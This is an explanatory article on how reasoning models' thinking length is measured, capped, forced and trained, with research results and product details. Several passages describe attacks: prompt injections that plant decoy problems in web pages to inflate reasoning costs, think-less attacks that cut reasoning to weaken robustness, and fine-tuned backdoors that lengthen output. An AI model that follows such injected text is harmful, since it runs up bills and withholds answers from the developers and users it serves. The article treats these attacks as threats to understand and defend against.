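# Controlling how much a reasoning model thinks, and attacks that make it skip or waste its thinking

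## Reasoning tokens, thinking budgets and who can change them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work, called a *reasoning trace*, before it answers. In the trace, it may set up an equation, try a guess, find a mistake and start again. An ordinary chat model starts its reply immediately. Both kinds of model generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early reasoning models, and the leading commercial models now work in much the same way.

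The length of the trace, counted in *reasoning tokens*, affects the price of a response, the wait for it and often its quality. Generating these tokens is one form of *test-time compute*, the computation a system uses to answer a request rather than to train. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) include repeated sampling, search and tool use among the other forms, and note that test-time compute typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

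### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user sends a 200-token math question. The model processes those tokens together, then generates the rest one token at a time, starting with the trace. It ends the trace by generating a special token, the *end-of-thinking marker*, and whatever follows is the answer. Most commercial products hide the trace or show only a summary of it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, describe this as two random draws. Given a prompt x, the model samples a trace r from p(r | x), then an answer y, which depends on both the prompt and the trace, from p(y | x, r). The marker that ends the trace is a token like any other, with some probability of appearing at each step, so the same prompt can produce a short trace on one run and a long one on the next. Any text before the marker can shift those probabilities. The software that runs the model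 can also override them by inserting the marker early or suppressing it, a technique called *budget forcing*.

The habit of writing long traces comes largely from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and a score makes the better ones more likely. The company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model made 16 attempts. A simple program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and a separate reward of equal weight went to attempts that kept their reasoning between the proper markers. The training algorithm then gave attempt i an advantage of

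A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where r_i is its reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and one counts only the reward for correctness, each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the former more probable and those of the latter less so.

That reward doesn't depend on length, yet traces grew steadily as accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The usual explanation is that a longer trace leaves room to check a step, abandon it and try another. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark these reversals. Further support comes from late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped, which suggests that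 the old limit had been cutting off some useful work. But a reward for correctness alone gives correct traces of 2,000 and 20,000 tokens the same score, so the rise in length is poor evidence that the model needed all the extra tokens.

### Four quantities behind the phrase "thinking budget"

A *thinking budget* is the number of reasoning tokens allowed or intended for a request, and these two numbers can differ. Suppose a developer limits a response to 10,000 tokens and asks for medium effort. The model generates 8,000 reasoning tokens and a 400-token answer, but it would have given the same answer after 2,000 reasoning tokens. The response limit, the requested effort, the reasoning tokens used, the answer length and the reasoning tokens that would have been enough are all separate quantities.

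The *hard cap*, here 10,000 tokens, is a limit that the serving software enforces. In OpenAI's developer interface, it covers the reasoning and answer together, and generation stops when their total reaches the cap. If the model is still reasoning at that point, the developer pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no answer. OpenAI therefore advises newcomers to leave at least 25,000 tokens of room. The cap also applies to each request separately. An agent, a program in which a model repeatedly calls tools and reads the results, may make many requests for one task, and Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* warns that the cap does not limit their combined total.

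*Requested effort*, such as "medium", is a setting that a user or developer uses to ask for more or less reasoning. Anthropic calls it "soft guidance". At every level, its Claude models still choose whether to reason at all for each request, which is called *mode selection*. Until recently, developers could also give Claude an explicit number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's 2025 guide *extended thinking* described that number as a maximum that the model might not use up, especially above 32,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject such a number and take an effort level instead.

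The *realised length*, 8,000 in the example, is the number of reasoning tokens the model actually generates. OpenAI says this is usually between a few hundred and tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Both companies report the exact count with the response, after the model has generated the tokens.

The remaining quantity is the part of the realised length that improves the answer. No interface reports it, and researchers have to estimate it by experiment. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took traces that had led to correct answers and split each into N steps. They then gave the model only the first k steps, inserted the end-of-thinking marker and made it answer. If k* is the smallest k at which the forced answer is correct, the redundancy of the trace is

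ρ = 1 − k*/N.

If the first 10 steps of a 40-step trace are sufficient, its redundancy is 75%. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across four openly available models and two sets of mathematics problems. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median k*, the number of steps needed, was one.

Those figures probably overstate the waste. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial traces to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%, so part of the effect depends on how well a model can continue from its own trace. The experiment also never tried k = 0, so it cannot distinguish a decisive first step from a problem that the model could have answered without reasoning. It also excluded wrong answers under a cap of 8,192 tokens, which tends to remove problems that need long reasoning. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) reports more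 moderate waste in programming, where about half of each stored trace could be removed without a significant change in accuracy on two coding benchmarks.

Researchers use *overthinking* to mean tokens that do not improve the answer or that make it worse. Overthinking is easier to identify afterwards than to prevent. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that longer traces contain more checking relative to the steps that lead to the solution (a correlation of 0.53). A check that finds no error looks redundant in hindsight, but the same check might have caught one on another attempt. The experimenter also needs the correct answer to locate k*, and nobody has that answer during a live request.

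Confusing the four quantities leads to wrong diagnoses. A model that hits its cap and a model that finishes with a wrong answer both score zero on an accuracy test, but a higher cap may help only the first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluations separately report truncation, wrong answers after completion and excess text.

### What the reasoning costs

For a single request, Liu and colleagues use a first-order model of the provider's cost:

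cost ≈ k (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

where k now stands for the cost of processing one token, including computing time, memory and energy. The table applies it to the 200-token question, first with its 8,000 tokens of reasoning, then with none, then with three times as many.

| Case | Input | Reasoning | Answer | Total | Reasoning share | Cost relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
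| Original | 200 | 8,000 | 400 | 8,600 | 93% | 1.00 |
| Reasoning removed | 200 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 0% | 0.07 |
| Reasoning tripled | 200 | 24,000 | 400 | 24,600 | 98% | 2.86 |

The question and answer total 600 tokens in every row. A user who sees only the question and answer has little besides the waiting time to guess which row applies, even though the most expensive row costs 41 times as much as the cheapest.

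Reasoning accounts for an even larger share of the cost at real prices, because providers charge more for generated tokens than for input and count reasoning as generated. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) lists the prices of GPT-5.5 Pro, an especially expensive OpenAI model, as $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. At those rates, the original request costs about $2.28, the version without reasoning $0.12 and the tripled version $6.60.

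The linear model also underestimates the computation needed for very long traces. To generate each token, the reasoning model attends to every token before it, so later tokens take more computation. One term in the total computation therefore grows with the square of the generated length, and tripling the reasoning in the example multiplies that term by more than eight. The linear model is a reasonable approximation for short and medium traces.

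A useful measure for attacks is the *amplification ratio*, the number of tokens the model generates divided by the number in the attacker's input. If the 200-token question were an attack, its ratio would be 42 in the original case and 122 in the tripled case.

### Who can change the length

The wording of a user's question can affect how much a model reasons. Anthropic tells developers that adding one sentence asking Claude to think hard, or to answer directly, can change whether it reasons on that turn, although asking for a direct answer does not work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5. A user can also prompt more reasoning by posing a laborious problem. In a chat product, the user sees the answer and perhaps a summary of the trace, but has no access to the cap.

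The developer, who builds an application on top of the model, can change the most: the choice of model, the token cap, the effort level, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and which outside material to include. Developers can see less of the reasoning itself. OpenAI returns token counts but not the reasoning text, and Anthropic returns a summary or nothing. Only whoever runs the model sees the full trace. That includes a developer who runs an openly available model on private hardware, who can also apply budget forcing directly.

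The author of a web page or file can also change the length of the trace. Applications fetch pages, documents, emails and code repositories and place their text in the prompt beside the user's question. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, so a stranger's text can alter the trace just as the user's can. Instructions hidden in material that the model should treat only as data are called a *prompt injection*. An attacker who uses one cannot change any settings and does not see the trace or the bill. Kumar and colleagues assume only that the attacker can place text where the application will read it and can test the attack on the target model or a similar one. Their attack plants a *decoy problem*, an irrelevant but laborious task, and aims to leave the answer to the user's question correct so that nobody has a reason to investigate.

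Whoever supplied or fine-tuned the model can change its behaviour before a developer builds an application with it. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a chosen set of examples, and it can install a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, list several backdoors that lengthen a model's output or reasoning. The attacker doesn't need to see later requests, but the trigger has to get into them somehow. If the developer's tests don't include the trigger, the model will behave normally in them.

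### Who pays

Under per-token pricing, whoever calls the model through its API, usually the developer, pays for the tokens. Anthropic charges for every reasoning token generated, even when it returns only a summary or no reasoning text. If a reasoning trace stays in the conversation, Anthropic charges for it again as input on later turns.

Under a flat fee, such as a monthly subscription, the user pays the same for 600 tokens as for 24,600, and the company behind the product covers the difference. If that company runs its own model, it loses computing capacity. If it is a smaller firm that buys tokens from a model provider, it pays for the extra tokens that a planted decoy problem adds, while its income stays fixed.

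These arrangements affect who would attack whom. Users who ask for needless reasoning harm themselves if they pay by the token, and harm the provider if they have a subscription. Liu and colleagues build their threat model around subscription and free-trial accounts. Someone who poisons a page pays nothing under either scheme. Ordinary users on flat fees can still be harmed, because long traces occupy shared hardware and slow everyone's responses.

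### Too little reasoning and too much

Too little reasoning can make a model less accurate because it skips a step it needed. It can also make the model less secure, because the skipped step may be the one in which it would have recognised a malicious instruction. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of two early reasoning models, found that, with important exceptions, more reasoning often lowered the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Attackers therefore have a reason to shorten the reasoning trace before trying anything else. An input designed to do this is called a *think-less attack*.

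Too much reasoning wastes money and time. Zaremba and colleagues used *nerd sniping* to mean drawing a model into unusually long and unproductive reasoning. A *slowdown attack* is any attack meant to make a response more expensive or slower. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, includes both resource-intensive queries and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill for a pay-per-use service.

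A developer who lowers the hard cap to limit spending also makes the model more likely to run out of tokens on a legitimate, difficult question. An attacker can use up the same allowance by filling the trace with irrelevant work. The user then gets no answer, and whoever pays for the tokens is still charged for everything the model generated.

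## Stopping or prolonging reasoning from outside the model

Budget forcing changes the length of a reasoning trace without retraining the model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1* while looking for the simplest way to reproduce o1's gains from longer reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on 1,000 questions with traces from a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They controlled the length of the resulting model's reasoning only after training, while it was answering.

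### Budget forcing step by step

To enforce a maximum, the software counts reasoning tokens as the model generates them. At the limit, it inserts the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers from what it has worked out so far. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes an implementation that changes the scores a model gives every possible next token at each step. When the count reaches the budget, the software sets every score except the marker's to minus infinity, which gives the marker a probability of 1. A softer version, in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), starts raising the marker's score at about 95% of the budget, so the reasoning may end at a natural break before the software cuts it off.

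To enforce a minimum amount of reasoning, the software blocks the end-of-thinking marker when the model is about to generate it and appends the word "Wait" to the trace. The model then continues reasoning, often by checking its work. In one example, the s1 model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait" was appended, it reread the question, recounted and answered three.

Budget forcing raised the number of AIME 2024 problems the model solved from 15 of 30 (50.0%) to 17 (56.7%). The model solved 16 when the marker was blocked twice, and accuracy had leveled off by the sixth time. Blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops, and the trace must also fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

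Solving two more problems is weak evidence on its own. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two training sets whose AIME results differed by one problem, their 95% interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 percentage points. The evidence for choosing "Wait" is equally weak. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker twice left the AIME score at 50.0% whether they added "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing. Adding nothing also lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 93.0% to 90.2%.

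Later tests found smaller or less regular gains. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025), adding one "Wait" raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 44.9% to 45.6% under an 8,192-token limit, a change about as large as the reported uncertainty. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined s1 and four other models. The accuracy of s1 fluctuated after the fourth "Wait" because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 77.8% with zero, one or two additions of "Wait", and kept its previous answer about 98% of the time. Wu appended "Wait" to finished responses and sent the conversation back to the model, which differs slightly from blocking the end-of-thinking marker inside a trace.

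Wu's main objection concerns the rising curve of accuracy against tokens that made s1 well known. Most of the rise comes from the points where reasoning was capped. Lowering the cap on any model, including a chat model with no reasoning training, reduces accuracy because more problems lose steps they needed. These points are little evidence of whether a model can improve on what it does when left alone, even though they look like a benefit from extra reasoning when read from left to right. Only the few "Wait" points test for that improvement.

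### Setting an exact length

Combining the two interventions sets the trace to a fixed length. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), the software keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches a chosen number of tokens, then allows the end-of-thinking marker. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used a similar procedure, which also truncates longer traces, to test a 7-billion-parameter model on converting DNA, RNA and protein sequences character by character. The model's score rose between 256 and 512 tokens, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048, and then fell. The same model got none of these sequences exactly right in the main benchmark, so the scores at different lengths reflect partial credit.

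Another difficulty is that the software reaches each chosen length by cutting some traces and padding others, and neither kind may resemble a trace that would have ended there naturally. This difference can affect measured accuracy. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead resampled until a whole trace fit under a limit, accuracy rose as the limit fell, probably because naturally short traces tend to be those in which the model took the right approach from the start. The tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, required an average of 655 tries per problem.

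Asking for a length in the prompt takes less effort than budget forcing but is far less reliable. Muennighoff and colleagues found that token use stayed within the set limits in 100% of evaluation runs with budget forcing, but in 40% when the prompt stated a token limit, because the model could not count its tokens reliably. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used a similar total number of tokens.

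### A cap with an answer, and a cap without one

In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 8,000 reasoning tokens would have been enough. A plain cap of 4,000 tokens cuts the model off before it answers. If the software instead ends the reasoning at 3,600 tokens and leaves 400 for the answer, the model responds correctly within the same cap.

A plain cap can greatly reduce accuracy. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), lowering the cap on a small Qwen model from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 cut its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of attempts hit the limit. Forcing the model to answer recovers some of this loss, but how much depends on the task. In *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026), forced answers from another small Qwen model, capped at 4,000 tokens, raised its score by 56 points on graduate-level science questions but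 only 9 on AIME.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, forced answers from seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Stopping their reasoning at 1,500 tokens gave an average accuracy of 71.7%, against 76.9% for full runs, at an estimated 38% of the cost. Most of the loss was on hard questions. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only one point on MedQA, a medical benchmark. Multiple choice makes forced answers look good because a model can always pick an option, and these models were right 53.4% of the time with no reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, an unfinished trace may contain nothing that helps the model guess.

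A different model can answer from the interrupted reasoning. Wang and colleagues also gave the last 1,000 or so tokens of each interrupted trace to Jev, a model that chooses among options without generating text. With reasoning cut off at 1,500 tokens, this raised accuracy to 75.8% and slightly lowered the cost. However, Jev scored 68.0% without seeing any trace, so part of the improvement came from Jev's own ability.

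A benchmark score therefore depends on what the evaluator does when the budget runs out. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) isolates the effect of this choice by replaying 19,200 stored attempts by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, at 120 competition problems. A simulated controller runs up to 16 attempts, one after another, until it has used up its budget, then returns the most common answer among the finished attempts. Under the strict rule, it stops mid-attempt and discards the unfinished work. Under the advisory rule, it checks the budget only between attempts, so the last one can finish. The figures below are averages per problem for attempts labelled "high" effort.

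| Budget | Rule | Tokens spent | Tokens discarded at the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Strict | 4,000 | 3,436 | 18.5% |
| 4,000 | Advisory | 18,729 | 0 | 61.6% |
| 16,000 | Strict | 16,000 | 9,879 | 47.2% |
| 32,000 | Strict | 31,867 | 15,095 | 62.0% |

With the same model, traces and nominal budget, the strict rule scores 18.5% and the advisory rule scores 61.6%. The whole difference comes from cases where the strict rule returned no answer and the advisory rule returned a correct one. But the advisory rule used 4.7 times its budget, so the first two rows do not compare equal token use. Its score is closer to that of the strict rule at 32,000, with 59% of the tokens. Neither rule forces an answer from an unfinished attempt. Only about 6% of the interrupted attempts that the study could examine at 4,000 tokens already contained a complete boxed answer, so the replay does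 not show how much would have been recovered by budget forcing.

The choice can also change how models rank. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed by different methods to save memory. With a 32,000-token limit and no forced answer, one version beat a rival on MATH-500 by 39.0% to 27.8%. When the software forced an answer at 16,000 tokens, they scored 41.0% and 41.4%. The first version's earlier lead came almost entirely from finishing more of its reasoning traces.

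### Early exit

A fixed cap sets the same limit for easy and hard problems, and mode selection happens before the trace starts. With an early-exit rule, software instead monitors the trace as it grows and ends it when some signal suggests that the model has finished the useful part. A popular signal is a repeated answer. The software periodically copies the partial trace, appends a request for the final answer and records the reply. If the last few replies agree, it ends the trace.

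Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested whether any rule of this kind is safe. They generated one complete trace per problem, froze it, and queried its partial versions offline, in the densest schedule every 64 tokens. Since the queries could not affect the trace, they could replay thousands of stopping rules on identical reasoning. Each rule stops when at least a share s of the last W replies agree, with W between 1 and 30 and s at 60%, 80% or 100%. Varying the query schedule, the minimum length and a few other settings gave 3,520 rules. The saving counts the tokens that the queries generate:

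net saving = (full trace − tokens before the stop − query tokens) / full trace.

The tests covered two models and three sets of mathematics problems, with three runs for each model on each set. Before looking at held-out data, Mo and colleagues fixed three standards, each with a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum saving. They also required a positive saving in most of the 18 combinations. As a control, they applied the same procedure to DEER, an existing method. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops the reasoning if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability.

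| Minimum saving | Maximum loss | Smallest loss with repeated answers | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 points | 2.7 points | 0.3 points lost, 28.2% saved |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 6.2 points | 1.0 points lost, 29.6% saved |
| 30% | 3.5 points | 11.8 points | 2.8 points lost, 31.9% saved |

None of the 3,520 rules met any of the three standards. Only 40 kept the loss within one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. DEER met all three, and did so again on two models that Mo and colleagues had held back for confirmation.

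Repeated answers are an unreliable signal to stop because a model answers when queried, whether or not it has finished working out the problem. On one MATH-500 problem, a model replied 37 to ten queries in a row, and a rule requiring three matching replies would have stopped it at token 256. When allowed to continue, it reached the correct answer, 46. Across 1,500 traces from that model, the first run of three matching replies was correct only 50.5% of the time, against 90.7% for the completed traces. Early replies also depended heavily on how the query was worded. In the first tenth of a trace, two differently worded queries got different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end.

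Requiring more matching replies before stopping reduces the errors but saves fewer tokens. With twelve matching replies, the rule still saved 32% of the tokens, but in 216 cases it stopped the model at an answer that the full trace later changed. Had the model continued, it would have corrected a mistake in 155 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 16. Agreement between separate attempts at a problem is good evidence because one attempt can go wrong without the others. Successive queries of one trace share nearly all their reasoning, so they also share its mistakes.

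The result is limited because all the problems were competition mathematics with checkable answers, and some of the 18 combinations contained very few of them. When Mo and colleagues pooled the problems instead of giving each combination equal weight, the rules still failed, though the best one only narrowly. DEER differs from the agreement rules both in what it measures and in where it measures it. The confidence signal could save 13.9% within a one-point loss when applied at the agreement rules' checkpoints, about half of what it saved at natural breaks. Confidence therefore looks like the better signal, but it requires token probabilities, which Wang and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces don't expose.

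An early answer can still be useful as a draft. In *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) have the model draft an answer from a partial trace while it continues reasoning, then keep as much of the draft as the completed trace supports. This cut waiting time by up to 24.1% on coding and other long-form tasks. It does not save computation, because the model still completes the trace and also writes the draft.

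### How far the guarantee extends

Budget forcing caps the length of the trace, but the answer can still run long. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes "reasoning leakage", in which a model keeps reasoning in its answer after the software closes its trace. Guaranteeing a limit on total tokens therefore also requires a hard cap on the whole response, which can again leave the user without an answer. Telling the model to hurry is not an adequate substitute, because on harder problems some models then closed their traces almost at once and became less accurate. Wu found the opposite problem with the distilled R1 model, which kept reasoning when told to stop.

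With both limits in place, the bound holds for any prompt, even a hostile one, so caps are a natural defence against attacks that raise costs. But a cap counts every token the same way, whether the model is moving towards the solution, checking the same sum a third time, or working on a decoy problem in a web page. A forced minimum has the same weakness, since a model can reach it by repeating itself.

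## Training a model to follow a requested length or effort

Budget forcing interrupts reasoning that might otherwise have run far past the limit. Training can instead teach a model to follow a length or effort level requested in the prompt, so that it adjusts its reasoning from the first token.

### A reward for hitting a target length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in this way on mathematics problems. They ended each problem with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. Their method, *length-controlled policy optimisation*, uses the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1 with a different reward:

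reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|.

The first term rewards a correct answer. The second subtracts a penalty of α for each token the output runs over or under the target length. Aggarwal and Welleck set α to 0.0003. Length means the whole output, including the answer.

Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens and the model answers correctly in 1,500. The penalty for the extra 500 tokens is 0.0003 × 500 = 0.15, so the reward is 0.85. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0. A correct answer would score lower than that only if it missed the target by more than 3,333 tokens, so correctness outweighs length for almost any target in the range.

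Length still strongly affects training. If every attempt at a problem is correct, the rewards differ only in the length term, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns even small differences into large advantages.

This first version, L1-Exact, loses as much reward for a correct answer that is 500 tokens short as for one that is 500 tokens long. For users who only want a ceiling, Aggarwal and Welleck trained it further into L1-Max, with the reward

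reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (target length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer now generally earns more the shorter it is, and the 0.5 keeps a slightly late correct answer ahead of a wrong one. The table gives both rewards for a target of 1,000 tokens, assuming the same α in each.

| Output | L1-Exact reward | L1-Max reward |
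|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | −0.15 | 0 |

On mathematics, L1-Exact's average output length was within about 3% of the target, but long and short outputs cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18%, or roughly 370 tokens on a 2,000-token target. Length control was weaker on other subjects, with an average error of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. The general knowledge errors were largest at high targets, probably because the questions gave the model little to reason about. Another 500 training steps reduced the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at long targets.

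A learned limit is therefore looser than a cap, but the model uses its tokens better. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than its base model did under budget forcing. Some of this advantage may come from L1's additional training on short outputs rather than from the length instruction.

In one example, L1-Exact got a problem about complex numbers wrong with a target of 512 tokens and right with a target of 3,600. In the shorter output, it set up the problem correctly but miscalculated the sum of 104,976 and 186,624 as 391,600. In the longer one, it got the sum right and checked the square root that followed. Words associated with self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones.

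Larger developers have also used the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model with the L1-Exact reward and then the L1-Max reward, on five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Without such training, stating a token budget in the prompt has little effect. Zavidnyi and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, that it had 4,000 tokens for reasoning, but actually allowed it 64,000. Its average response to AIME problems fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400. The average was also 23,400 when they stated a budget of 16,000, so the size of the stated budget seems to have made no difference.

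### Effort levels in current products

OpenAI and Anthropic now control effort in their newest models with named levels. OpenAI lists seven, from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Anthropic lists five, from "low" to "max". Within a level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on hard ones. Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at "low", while at "high" it reasons on most requests that would benefit from it. Even at "max" it can skip reasoning when a request only passes back a tool's result, and it tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows.

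Anthropic's guide also explains that the software writes the effort level into the prompt. Like L1's target, the effort level is therefore text that the model has learned to respond to, although the guide doesn't describe the training. Neither company's guide gives a token count for any level, so a developer can't measure errors against a target the way Aggarwal and Welleck did, and has to measure typical usage on real requests instead.

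| Control | What kind of control it is | What remains up to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Response token limit | Hard cap on reasoning and answer together | Everything below the limit |
| Effort, "low" to "max" | Learned tendency | The length of the reasoning and, for Claude, whether to reason at all |
| "None" (OpenAI) or disabled thinking (Anthropic) | Switch, on some models only | How much working to put in the answer |

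OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, which performs more work at any effort level and charges for all of it.

Developers can no longer turn off thinking on some of the most capable models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject the "none" setting, while the faster GPT-6.1 Terra accepts it. According to the Amazon Web Services guide *Adaptive thinking*, developers cannot disable thinking on Claude Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 but can on Opus 4.8.

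### A lower default in Claude Code

Few people change an effort setting, so the provider's default can affect quality for many users. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its programming agent, with "high" effort as the default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to "medium". *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that medium effort had performed slightly worse in internal tests, but with much less delay on most tasks.

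Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported that in the meantime, Pro subscribers could not change the effort level in Claude's desktop version or in Cowork, a related product.

It is hard to tell from this episode how much the lower setting reduced quality. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an added instruction limited the model's final responses to under 100 words unless the task required more. Complaints about the lower default began before either fault, but Anthropic did not publish a measurement of its effect alone. Anthropic's internal tests also failed at first to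 reproduce the problems users reported. A small average loss in such tests can hide a larger loss on difficult tasks, which is also where forced answers lost most of their accuracy.

The brevity instruction restricted only the visible text, not the reasoning. Anthropic had found no regression in several weeks of testing, but a later, broader set of evaluations included one on which the instruction lowered performance by 3%.

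### Switching reasoning off is incomplete

Many openly available models have a thinking mode and a no-thinking mode, and a control word in the prompt selects between them. In no-thinking mode, the model answers with an empty reasoning trace. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well Qwen3-8B separates the two modes, comparing it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model with no thinking mode.

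| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking | Qwen3-8B, no thinking | Older chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens |
| GPQA | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 30.2%, 775 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 59.9%, 703 tokens |

The switch greatly reduces both length and accuracy, but on AIME the no-thinking outputs were still more than twice as long as the chat model's. In one of them, Qwen3-8B worked through the problem in its answer, wrote that a step was incorrect and tried again. Wang and colleagues used another model, gpt-oss-20b, to classify outputs from three sizes of Qwen3. It labelled 92 to 100% of the no-thinking outputs as containing *implicit reasoning*, meaning working or reflection in the answer despite an empty trace.

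That percentage probably overstates the leakage. The prompt in their published example asks for step-by-step reasoning, so an ordinary worked solution could also count as implicit reasoning. They also report no classifications for the older chat model. Reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" were rare too, appearing 646 times in the no-thinking outputs on MATH-500, compared with 83,703 in thinking mode.

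Wang and colleagues made a more convincing comparison by fine-tuning two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one only on direct answers and the other on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. In no-thinking mode on MATH-500, the mixed model averaged 2,971 tokens and scored 77.4%, while the direct-answer model averaged 430 tokens and scored 53.1%. The mixed model used 64,622 reflection words and the direct-answer model used none. But on AIME 2024, the mixed model averaged 854 tokens, compared with 583 for the direct-answer model, and used one reflection word. The amount of reasoning that leaks into no-thinking mode therefore varies greatly between problem sets.

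The order of training also matters. With 20,000 examples, teaching long reasoning first and adding direct answers in a second stage cut no-thinking outputs on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. Using different questions for the two kinds of example and including more direct-answer examples also helped. A recipe combining these changes cut no-thinking length on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585 and maintained accuracy in both modes. Some leakage remained, with reflection words falling from 5,917 to 522.

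This leakage can mislead a developer who looks only at the number of reasoning tokens. That count can be zero while the answer itself contains thousands of tokens of reasoning, which cost the same to generate. A model's score in no-thinking mode is therefore a poor estimate of how well it does without reasoning.

### Budget internalization

Training can also shorten reasoning when nobody has asked for that. To save computation, developers usually cap the length of each attempt during reinforcement learning, and an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer earns no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models trained this way improve at budgets near the cap but gain little from a larger budget after training, even when their base models would gain a lot. They call this *budget internalization*.

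They trained three small models on mathematics problems, each under two caps, and tested them on AIME 2024 and 2025. The table compares each trained model with its base model at the same budget, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the average output length at the largest budget, before and after training.

| Model | Training cap | Change at the cap | Change at the largest budget | Average length |
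|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 (at 64,000) | 27,320 → 4,970 |
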